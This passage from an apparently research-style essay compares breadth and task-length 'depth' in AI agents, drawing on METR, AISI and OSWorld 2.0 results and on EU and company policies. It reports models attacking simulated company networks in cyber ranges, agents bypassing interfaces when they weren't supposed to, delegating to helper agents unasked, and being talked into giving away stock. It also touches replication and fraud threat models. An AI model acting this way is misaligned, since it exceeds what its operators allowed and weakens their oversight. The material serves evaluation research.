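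| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | |

METR gave no horizon for video because a video's length hardly affected success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about a long video may need only a few facts from it, so the number of steps needn't grow with the running time. Length also seemed to matter little on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. A job's price should be a fair guide to the hours it takes, but it had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. In January 2026 one of the original METR study's main authors wrote that he still didn't know why.

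The gaps between domains are too large for depth to carry over in full. In the same January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR also expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all the tasks people pay for.

The exact ratios are less certain. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes predicting human completion times from model scores, objects that METR's estimates for other domains depend on rules of thumb for each benchmark and on strong assumptions about how tasks are built. METR itself calls the result for any one benchmark fairly noisy.

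### Why similar growth rates prove little

If horizons in two domains double at the same rate, the shorter one trails the longer by a fixed time. With a doubling every four months, a horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or about 23 months. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind software. An evaluator could then use today's software horizon as a forecast of the computer-use horizon two years from now.

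Using a past ratio to estimate one domain's time horizon from another's fails when the two horizons grow at different rates. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months, as in self-driving, grows 2.3-fold. The ratio between them changes by a factor of 28, so an evaluator who relied on the old ratio would be off by that factor.

Even identical rates wouldn't show that skill carries over. METR's trend lines follow the best models over several years, so release date is a confounder here, as it is in the factor studies.

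The benchmarks also cover domains where steady growth is more likely. METR notes that benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that people may build benchmarks mainly where they expect progress soon. The benchmarks include almost no management or nursing tasks, although METR describes these as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

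### Cybersecurity

AISI tracks horizons on its own collection of self-contained hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

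Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

AISI calculates from METR's data that software time horizons at 80% success have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is close to the 4.7 months for cybersecurity, but METR's software collection includes cybersecurity tasks, and both domains consist mostly of writing code and typing commands. The similar rates support the claim that depth carries over between closely related domains, but they are not evidence about distant ones, such as persuading people or managing a supply chain.

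AISI also runs longer tests called cyber ranges, in which a model starts with access to a small simulated company network and attacks it. The network has no active defences. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the steps were equally hard and independent, the models' success rates per step would be 98.4% and 96.3%. The two models had looked almost identical on the shorter tasks, but Mythos Preview completed this longer one twice as often, although ten attempts each are too few to be sure of the difference.

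### Computer use in 2026

Kapoor and colleagues write that horizons in visual computer use are one to two orders of magnitude shorter than on text. They cite Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), which took the figure from METR. The figure in both publications therefore comes from a single estimate that METR made in 2025.

METR suggested that poor perception was part of the cause. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a test of operating a desktop computer, had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where an agent can read a web page's underlying code instead of looking at a picture of it, so poor perception can't be the whole explanation.

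*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first version. To complete an expense claim, for example, the agent has to read a policy, match receipts to bank records, recover an employee's details from an old report, react to an email that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency. The best model tested in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

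A rough calculation that uses METR's slope of 0.6 and assumes every task took the median time gives a horizon of about 20 minutes for this result. The same model's score of 83.5% on the older test gives about 13 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a software horizon of about 12 hours, 36 times the larger of these figures. The real gap may be wider, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. Neither model reached a 50% success rate at any task length the benchmark covers. The gap seems to have been about the same size a year after METR's comparison.

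Length still mattered within the benchmark. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that were longer. But short tasks were often hard too. The study rated a task as hard for AI if the models earned less than 30% of the available credit on average. By this standard, 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard, as were 44% of those that take less than half an hour, though the 44% may come from as few as nine tasks. The study reasonably concludes that trends found in software transfer only partially to computer use.

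Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. This score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit on the full set of tasks.

OpenAI's figures also allow a small test of whether rankings carry over between models released close together.

| Model | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Computer use (OSWorld 2.0, partial credit) | Exploiting known software flaws (ExploitGym) |
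|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 72.6% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 70.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 65.7% | 30.3% |

The three models rank in the same order on command-line work and computer use, two domains with very different horizons. The lower two swap places on exploiting software flaws, although that domain seems closer to command-line work than computer use does. Three models are too few to show whether skill carries over, and these are scores on whole benchmarks instead of horizons. Still, the results suggest that a ranking in one domain is a helpful but unreliable guide to the ranking in another.

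### Planning and execution

A model can fail a long task because it chose the wrong steps or because it carried out the right steps badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task in which only the second kind of failure is possible. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to execute the plan.

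All but the two smallest models in the first experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no errors by the fifteenth turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though smaller ones could already do each step. Since the task required no extra knowledge, the larger models' advantage must have come from greater reliability.

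The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to test whether the length of the conversation or the models' own mistakes caused this. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect on turn 100, so length wasn't the problem for them. Accuracy on turn 100 dropped as the researchers put more errors into the history. The models seem to have continued the pattern of errors, and larger size didn't prevent this. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering weren't affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

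Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could take in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432. If errors are independent, those results correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. A difference of 0.04 percentage points, too small for any ordinary test to detect, produced a fivefold difference in how many numbers the models could add.

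These findings weaken the common argument that a model can't plan if it fails on a long task. Shojaee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models eventually fail when a puzzle gets longer, and took this as a sign that the models' thinking was an illusion. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models must have known the correct plan, because they followed it for many steps before they failed.

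These results don't show that execution explains most failures on real tasks. An agent with access to a calculator could add up the numbers with one command. Numbers can also be added in any order, so 2,176 additions in one turn require far fewer than 2,176 sequential steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that the single-turn task could be done in parallel, and that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

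A more direct test would be to give an agent a correct plan for real tasks it fails. If its success rate rose from 20% to 70%, planning was the main obstacle. If it rose only to 25%, the agent mostly failed at carrying out the plan. But a fixed plan helps only when the situation stays the same, and *OSWorld 2.0* includes tasks where the situation changes. In one, an agent is processing purchase orders when a message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected spreadsheet row, which is an execution error. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval, so it was working from an outdated plan.

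The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* handled individual actions well but lost track of the overall task. They dropped instructions, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Keeping a running total is a task that can't reveal most of these failures, because nothing in it changes unexpectedly and the agent has nobody to ask.

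### Projects that last for days

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed several projects in which agents worked for a week or more. The four below show how uneven the results are.

| Project | Duration | What the agents achieved | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C compiler (Anthropic) | 2 weeks | Passed 99% of a standard test suite and compiled the Linux kernel | At about 100,000 lines of code, repairs began to break features that worked |
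| A web browser (Cursor) | 1 week | Displayed real websites | Only two or three of the many agents did effective work until the developers organised them in a hierarchy |
| A small office shop (Anthropic and Andon Labs) | Weeks | Made a weekly profit in its second phase | People talked the agent into giving away stock |
| The video game Pokémon | Weeks | Won battles and advanced the story | Stayed stuck in one cave for about 80 hours |

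The software projects produced far more finished work than the Pokémon game, although a child can finish Pokémon. One likely reason is that software comes with tests. An agent that has forgotten why it wrote a piece of code can still run the tests to see what is broken, so it doesn't have to remember the whole plan. The compiler project, which cost about $20,000, also ran inside a large framework that people had built to organise the agents. The project is good evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks when people have structured the work, but much weaker evidence that an agent could have devised that structure.

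The compiler's failure is informative because it appeared only after the program had grown large. Each repair may have been reasonable by itself, but the agents could no longer foresee how it would affect the rest of the program. No number of shorter coding tasks would have exposed this problem.

The shop failed in a different way. Its agent had to deal with customers who wanted something from it, and programming skill does little to help an agent resist a persuasive customer. An agent running a long fraud would also face people like this, along with some who were trying to catch it.

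Elapsed time can overstate how much planning a project required. The app-publishing test lasted ten days, but the agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes and then waited for Apple. During the wait, without being asked, it handed the status checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. That change and its failure to keep track of credentials are better evidence about its long-horizon planning than the length of the test.

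These are single runs under different conditions, and most are described only by the people who ran them, so they can't be used to compare models.

### Three explanations for longer horizons

Models might be getting better at long tasks because they have a general ability to plan that applies to any subject. They might instead have learned many separate skills, each useful for one kind of long task. Or they might make fewer mistakes per step, which would let them complete longer tasks without planning any differently.

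Long-task skills may be separate partly because models improve at the kinds of tasks developers train them on. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time, and that most of these were hacking challenges or machine-learning projects. Developers were already training on such tasks for commercial reasons. Training on more of them could therefore raise a model's measured horizon without making it better at other kinds of long tasks. METR's collection has since grown, but the argument still applies to any set of tasks that resembles the training data. The large differences in horizon between domains also fit this explanation.

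The experiment with running totals strongly supports the reliability explanation, since small gains per step made a large difference to task length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) looked for a related pattern in METR's data. It found no evidence that the risk of failure declines as an agent gets further into a task, though this result depends on an assumption needed to compare tasks of different lengths. If the hard part were finding a good plan at the start, we would expect the risk to fall once the agent had found one. Finding no such decline is mild evidence that mistakes remain a danger throughout the task.

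Chance mistakes can't be the full explanation, though. GPT-5 got the same result on all six attempts at about two thirds of the tasks close to its horizon. If each attempt were a coin toss, all six would agree on only about 3% of those tasks. Most of the results must have depended on something about the particular task, such as whether it required a skill the model lacked. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is further evidence against chance alone, because it wouldn't exist if every extra minute added the same risk of a mistake.

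The best argument for a general planning ability comes from the failures in *OSWorld 2.0*. Forgetting an instruction or ignoring new information would spoil a long task in any domain, so fixing either problem should help in all of them. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can keep searchable notes when its working memory fills up, and that it is better than earlier models at taking in new requirements without losing track of the original goal. If such changes let the model complete longer tasks in domains where it had received no special training, that would be good evidence for a shared ability, but none of these studies has tested this.

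The three explanations lead to different forecasts for an untested domain. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a model with a ten-hour software horizon could negotiate the purchase of a building over several weeks.

- If planning is a general ability, the model should manage negotiations of roughly comparable length once it can write the emails and understand the contracts.
- If it has learned separate skills, the software horizon is almost no guide, and the answer depends on whether its training included anything like negotiation.
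- If reliability is what matters, the evaluator can test single steps of a negotiation and calculate the rest. A model that handles 90% of them correctly would get through about 7 steps half the time, and one that handles 99% would get through about 69.

The last forecast is easy to make and to check against whole negotiations. If the model completes far fewer than predicted, it is failing at something between the steps, such as remembering its limits or noticing that the seller's position has changed. If it completes far more, it is probably recovering from its mistakes.

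On present evidence, reliability and separate skills together explain more of a model's performance on long tasks than a general planning ability does. If a model can complete long software tasks, that is a reason to expect it to do well on other long technical tasks, and a weaker reason to rank it highly elsewhere. An evaluator can't infer from it how long a task the model could manage in a very different domain, where the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

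This matters for harmful projects that combine domains, because a short task in a weak domain can be a greater obstacle than a long task in a strong one. Suppose a project needs ten hours of programming and half an hour of filling in forms on screen, and the model's horizon is ten hours for programming but 50 times shorter, or 12 minutes, for using a screen. With METR's slope of 0.6, the model has a 50% chance of completing the programming and a 31% chance of completing the forms. If it gets one independent try at each, it has a 16% chance of completing both.

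As with replication, a model can avoid the obstacle if there is another route, such as submitting the forms through code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, sometimes when they weren't supposed to.

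## Whether evaluations should report two measures

The argument for reporting breadth and depth separately has four premises:

1. Breadth and depth can differ between systems.
2. Some dangers depend more on one than on the other.
3. A single score hides the difference.
4. The extra measurement is worth its cost.

An evaluator could accept any three of these and still reject the conclusion.

### Whether real systems differ enough

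Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that current systems may be capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. A sceptic could accept this but argue that it matters little for the leading language models. One general factor accounts for most of the variation in their benchmark scores, so a second measure might provide mostly the same information as the first.

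But two measures can be highly correlated and still disagree about particular models. If breadth and depth each follow a bell curve across models and correlate at r, the chance that they put two randomly chosen models in opposite orders is

$$P(\text{disagree}) = \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, breadth and depth measures rank about 14% of model pairs in opposite orders. The correlation is probably lower among models released close together, and at 0.5 the share would be about a third. Some of these differences would be too small to matter, and others would be due to chance in noisy tests. Still, an evaluator comparing this year's models would often get different rankings from the two measures.

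### Whether any danger depends more on one

The second premise has the least direct support, because no published study has compared how well breadth and depth each predict a danger when the other is held fixed. A critic could add that successful replication may depend on one particular skill, such as passing an identity check, and that deception depends heavily on a model's willingness to deceive. Neither that skill nor that willingness is the same as general breadth or depth.

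Replication seems to depend more on breadth when an agent can retry unnoticed, and more on depth when one failure ends the attempt. This makes the premise plausible for replication but barely supports it for deception.

There is also a practical reason to report breadth and depth separately until the evidence improves. Reporting only an average would lose the separate scores, which readers could always average later. This supports recording both, but it doesn't yet justify a safety rule based on them.

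### Breadth at each task length

An evaluator can report both by choosing a task length, counting the types of task a system completes at that length, and then repeating the count for longer tasks. With N task types,

$$B(t) = \frac{\text{number of types the system completes at length } t}{N}$$

where "completes" means that it succeeds at least half the time. Suppose two invented systems, X and Y, attempt ten types of task that take a skilled person ten minutes, two hours or two days. The table shows the longest tasks of each type that they complete, assuming that they also complete the shorter ones.

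| Task type | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2 days | 2 days |
| Running servers | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Analysing data | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Testing software | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Research on the web | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Filling in forms | 10 minutes | None |
| Answering customers | 10 minutes | None |
| Negotiating | 10 minutes | None |
| Bookkeeping | 10 minutes | None |
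| Editing video | None | None |

Counting the types at each length gives a much shorter table:

| Task length | X completes | Y completes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% of types | 50% of types |
| 2 hours | 40% | 50% |
| 2 days | 10% | 40% |

System X does better on ten-minute tasks and system Y does better on two-hour and two-day tasks, so their order reverses somewhere between ten minutes and two hours. A single average would not show this difference, because each system completes 14 of the 30 combinations of task type and length, or 47%.

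An evaluator who can report only two numbers could report breadth as the share of task types a system can do at a length of ten minutes, and depth as the median of the longest lengths it can manage across the types it can do. On these measures, X has a breadth of 90% and a depth of ten minutes, and Y has a breadth of 50% and a depth of two days. X could carry out a fraud that requires short emails, forms and bookkeeping. Y could not, but it could do two days of work inside a company's servers, which is beyond X.

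### Objections to splitting the score

Regulators often need a yes or a no, and a rule with two conditions can provide one. If regulators required extra safeguards for any system averaging 50% or more, the rule would apply to neither X nor Y. A rule covering any system that completed 80% of task types at ten minutes, or 30% at two days, would apply to both. But it would also produce more false alarms, because a system could meet either condition by chance.

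Another objection is that two numbers also leave out a great deal, so there is no principled reason to stop at two. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey of agents around five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. X and Y omit most of these, along with propensity and openness. They also don't show which types of task a system can do, so they need to be reported alongside the longer table.

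The objection that two is not a special number is right, but evaluators can calculate both breadth and depth from the same set of runs if they have recorded the type and length of every task. Measuring how well an agent learns from experience would require a new experiment. Evaluators should add other measures where these would change a decision, as a measure of propensity clearly would for deception.

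### How this relates to t-AGI

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a scale that combines breadth across tasks with task length. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would answer trivia questions and recognise objects. A one-day AGI would negotiate business deals and develop new apps, and a one-month AGI would carry out medium-term plans such as founding a start-up. The time limit applies to the experts, and the definition does not specify how much computing the system uses.

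t-AGI fixes the required breadth at "most tasks" and measures the longest t at which a system still reaches it. This is a useful summary of progress towards AI that can do nearly everything, but as a measure of danger it can miss a system like Y. If succeeding half the time counted as beating most experts, X would be a ten-minute AGI, while Y would not qualify at any length, because five task types out of ten is not most of them. Y would therefore look less advanced than X, even though it can do two days of work in four fields.

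Ngo claims that tasks of the same length become feasible closer together than people might otherwise expect, not that they all become feasible at once. METR found different horizons in software and in computer use, which suggests that the gaps can still be very large. Reporting the share of task types at every length, instead of only the length at which the share passes a half, would show those gaps.

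### How to spend 400 runs

The fourth premise is that long tasks are slow to build and expensive to run, which leaves less money for better prompts or tests of specific threats. Suppose an evaluator can afford 400 runs, enough for five attempts at each of 80 tasks. Those tasks could cover 40 types at two lengths or ten types at eight lengths. In the wide design, each type has one task that takes a skilled person 15 minutes and another that takes 32 hours. In the deep design, the lengths double from 15 minutes up to 32 hours.

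| | 40 types, 2 lengths | 10 types, 8 lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error in the share of types completed at one length | ±15 points | ±31 points |
| Chance of including a type the system can't do, if it can't do one in ten | 99% | 65% |
| Where the results can place the horizon for one type | Below 15 minutes, above 32 hours or in between | Between two neighbouring lengths |
| Human time represented by all 400 runs | 6,450 hours | 3,190 hours |

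The margins assume that the evaluator picks the types at random and that the system completes about half of them. The wide design is much better at finding gaps. If a threat depends on one particular type out of the 40, a random sample of ten will miss it 75% of the time.

The wide design is much worse at measuring how far a system gets within a type. With METR's usual slope, a system with a one-hour horizon would pass 77% of attempts at the 15-minute task and 5% at the 32-hour one. A system with an eight-hour horizon would pass 95% and 23%. By the 50% standard, both systems complete the short task and fail the long one, so their results on any single type would look nearly the same.

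Across all 40 types, the difference between 77% and 95% would be easy to see, and the evaluator could use it to estimate an average horizon. But that estimate depends on METR's curve, which two lengths can't test because a line through two points always fits. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which is a reason to check the curve. The deep design can check it, but only for its ten types.

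Neither design gives much information about a single combination of type and length. If the evaluator counts three successes in five attempts as a pass, a task with a true success rate of 30% would pass about 16% of the time. A system with that success rate on every type would therefore appear to complete about one in six of them, even though it falls short on all of them. Repeated attempts at one task also tend to give the same result. Five different tasks with one attempt each would represent the type better, but the evaluator would have to build 400 tasks instead of 80.

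The number of runs is also a poor guide to cost. If computing costs rise in proportion to the time humans need for a task, the wide design costs about twice as much as the deep one, because half its runs use the longest tasks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which contains the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, lists large enough samples and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but it lets evaluators choose between more task types and more task lengths.

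A staged design avoids much of the problem. The evaluator could first test all 40 types at 15 minutes, which takes 200 runs. The other 200 runs would test eight types at five longer lengths. The evaluator would choose types that a realistic threat requires and on which the system did well in the short version. This design could miss great depth in a type that nobody thought relevant, but it measures breadth about as precisely as the wide design, and it measures depth where it is most likely to matter. The second measure therefore seems worth adding, particularly for developers who already run hundreds of tasks and could begin by labelling them by type and length.

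### Testing only the skills a threat requires

Some evaluators would skip general measures and test what a specific threat requires, as RepliBench does for replication. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities that concern EU regulators. They argue that common benchmarks were not designed to measure such risks, which is a reason to consider testing for specific threats instead. A high score on those benchmarks could therefore come from abilities that have little to do with serious harm.

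This view is right for threats that evaluators already understand. To find out whether a model can copy itself to a new server, evaluators should ask it to do so, because inferring the answer from its breadth across forty kinds of office work only adds error. Threat-specific tests also avoid the awkward choice of which task types to put on a general list.

These evaluations cover only the threats and routes that somebody has thought of. They are also expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers need a cheap way to decide which models require the full set. The *Code of Practice for GPAI*, for example, lets a model count as similarly safe to an approved one if, among other conditions, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all at or below the approved model's, within a negligible margin of error.

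If the three task lengths served as the benchmarks, X would fail the comparison with Y at ten minutes, and Y would fail the comparison with X at two hours and two days. Because the comparison must hold on all benchmarks, approval of one would not excuse the other from a full assessment, even though their equal averages would suggest that it should.

A general table of test results helps evaluators notice unexpected abilities and decide which models need closer study. A threat-specific test gives better evidence about a known danger, and its results can go in the same kind of table. For replication, the rows would list the required skills, and the columns would show how long the system can keep using each one.

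### What the EU's AI Act counts

The EU's AI Act sorts models in two stages, and the first is about breadth. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't mention the length of the tasks.

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure this generality. They reduce 14 cognitive abilities to four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. An evaluator scores a model in each domain and combines the scores. Burden and colleagues discuss several kinds of average without choosing one, and the choice can change how models rank. A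 model that scores 90 in three domains and 10 in the fourth has an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean of 52 and a harmonic mean of 30. A model that scores 60 in every domain has a mean of 60 on all three measures, so it ranks below the first model on the arithmetic mean and above it on the other two.

The second stage identifies general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, as amended up to July 2026, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't measure breadth or depth.

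The European Commission can also place a model in this class itself, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, one point covers the number of tasks a model can do, its ability to adapt to new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Officials could therefore give great weight to a model's ability to work alone, but the criteria include no method for comparing a broad model with a deep one.

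The order of the two stages could create a gap. A system with great depth in one field and little breadth might not count as general-purpose, and the rules on systemic risk would then not apply to it. For now the gap is mostly theoretical, because an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model, as the European Commission points out.

The Act allows for better measures. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and its systemic risk. One score may not predict all three well. If a danger depends mainly on depth, the best predictor of generality could predict that danger poorly.

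*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) nevertheless recommends a single score. It proposes combining six benchmarks, using weights from principal component analysis, and setting the threshold at the score of a reference model. The worked example uses GPT-4o as the reference and only four of the benchmarks, which test knowledge, science, maths and short programs. The two omitted benchmarks, on repairing software and building machine-learning systems, contain the longer tasks, so the example provides little information about depth.

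Hobbhahn and his co-authors also suggest saving money by ruling out any model that does badly on individual benchmarks. That makes sense if abilities always rise together, but it could wrongly rule out a specialised agent that does badly on a science quiz and can work for days on a computer network. They acknowledge that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities, and they want officials to be able to replace the method when a better one appears.

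The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* comes closer to separating the two measures. It lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk, with separate items for operating autonomously, learning new tasks, long-horizon planning, self-replication, deception and evading human oversight. No item covers the number of task types a model can do, though learning new tasks and handling several kinds of media both relate to breadth. Companies are meant to consider the listed capabilities when they look for risks, but the list doesn't set a scale for any of them.

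### Tiers, research priorities and company policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, rates breadth separately and then combines it with other properties. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) counts how many of three properties a system is strong in, namely autonomy, generality (breadth) and intelligence. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

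| Tier | Strong in | Main requirement before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | None |
| 1 | One | Safety audits |
| 2 | Two | An approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | All three | Formal verification that the system meets its specification |

A fourth tier, based only on computing power, would be off limits until countries agreed to lift the cap. The institute puts AlphaFold in tier 1 because it is intelligent but narrow and not autonomous. GPT-3 is also in tier 1 because it was general but not very competent. OpenAI's o3 is in tier 2 because it is both general and intelligent. A narrow agent that was intelligent and highly autonomous would also be in tier 2, although it would pose quite different dangers.

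Autonomy in this scheme also differs from depth. It covers tasks with many steps, but also complex real-world actions taken without much supervision. One of the institute's examples is a financial trading bot, which may act without approval all day even though each trade is a very short task. A system can therefore be highly autonomous with almost no depth in the sense used here.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, in which more than 100 contributors set out priorities for AI safety research, uses breadth to limit its scope, covering general-purpose systems but not narrow ones such as self-driving cars. It lists autonomous action and planning among the abilities that could undermine human control, along with persuasion, cyberattacks and acquiring resources. Its glossary links breadth and autonomy by defining AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans and adding that this implies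 a high degree of autonomy. That inference is sound if "most cognitive work" includes projects that last for months. A test made up of short tasks could not support it, as system X shows.

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI developer to publish a policy tying safeguards to levels of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. Only some of these policies name breadth or depth.

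In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, a checkpoint that combined breadth and depth. This is close to one cell of the table for X and Y, limited to software. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed as current that November, had separate research categories for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication but none for breadth.

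Anthropic has since moved away from a policy built mainly around fixed levels. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with notes on safety levels in an appendix. Unlike a simple threshold, a risk report can include a full table of task types and lengths.

| Rule or framework | Breadth | Depth or autonomy | Treatment |
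|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Wide range of tasks | Not included | Breadth only |
| AI Act, computing threshold | Not included | Not included | Neither |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Number of tasks, adaptability | Autonomy, tools | Named separately, judged together |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Learning new tasks | Autonomy, long-horizon planning | Separate, with no scale |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | Several subjects | Two benchmarks of longer work | Merged into one score |
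| Future of Life Institute tiers | Generality | Autonomy | Rated separately, then counted together |
| Singapore Consensus | General-purpose systems | Autonomous action and planning | Separate in its list of risks, merged in its definition of AGI |
| Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint | Wide range of software tasks | Two to eight hours | Merged into one condition |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Not included | Long-range autonomy | Autonomy only |
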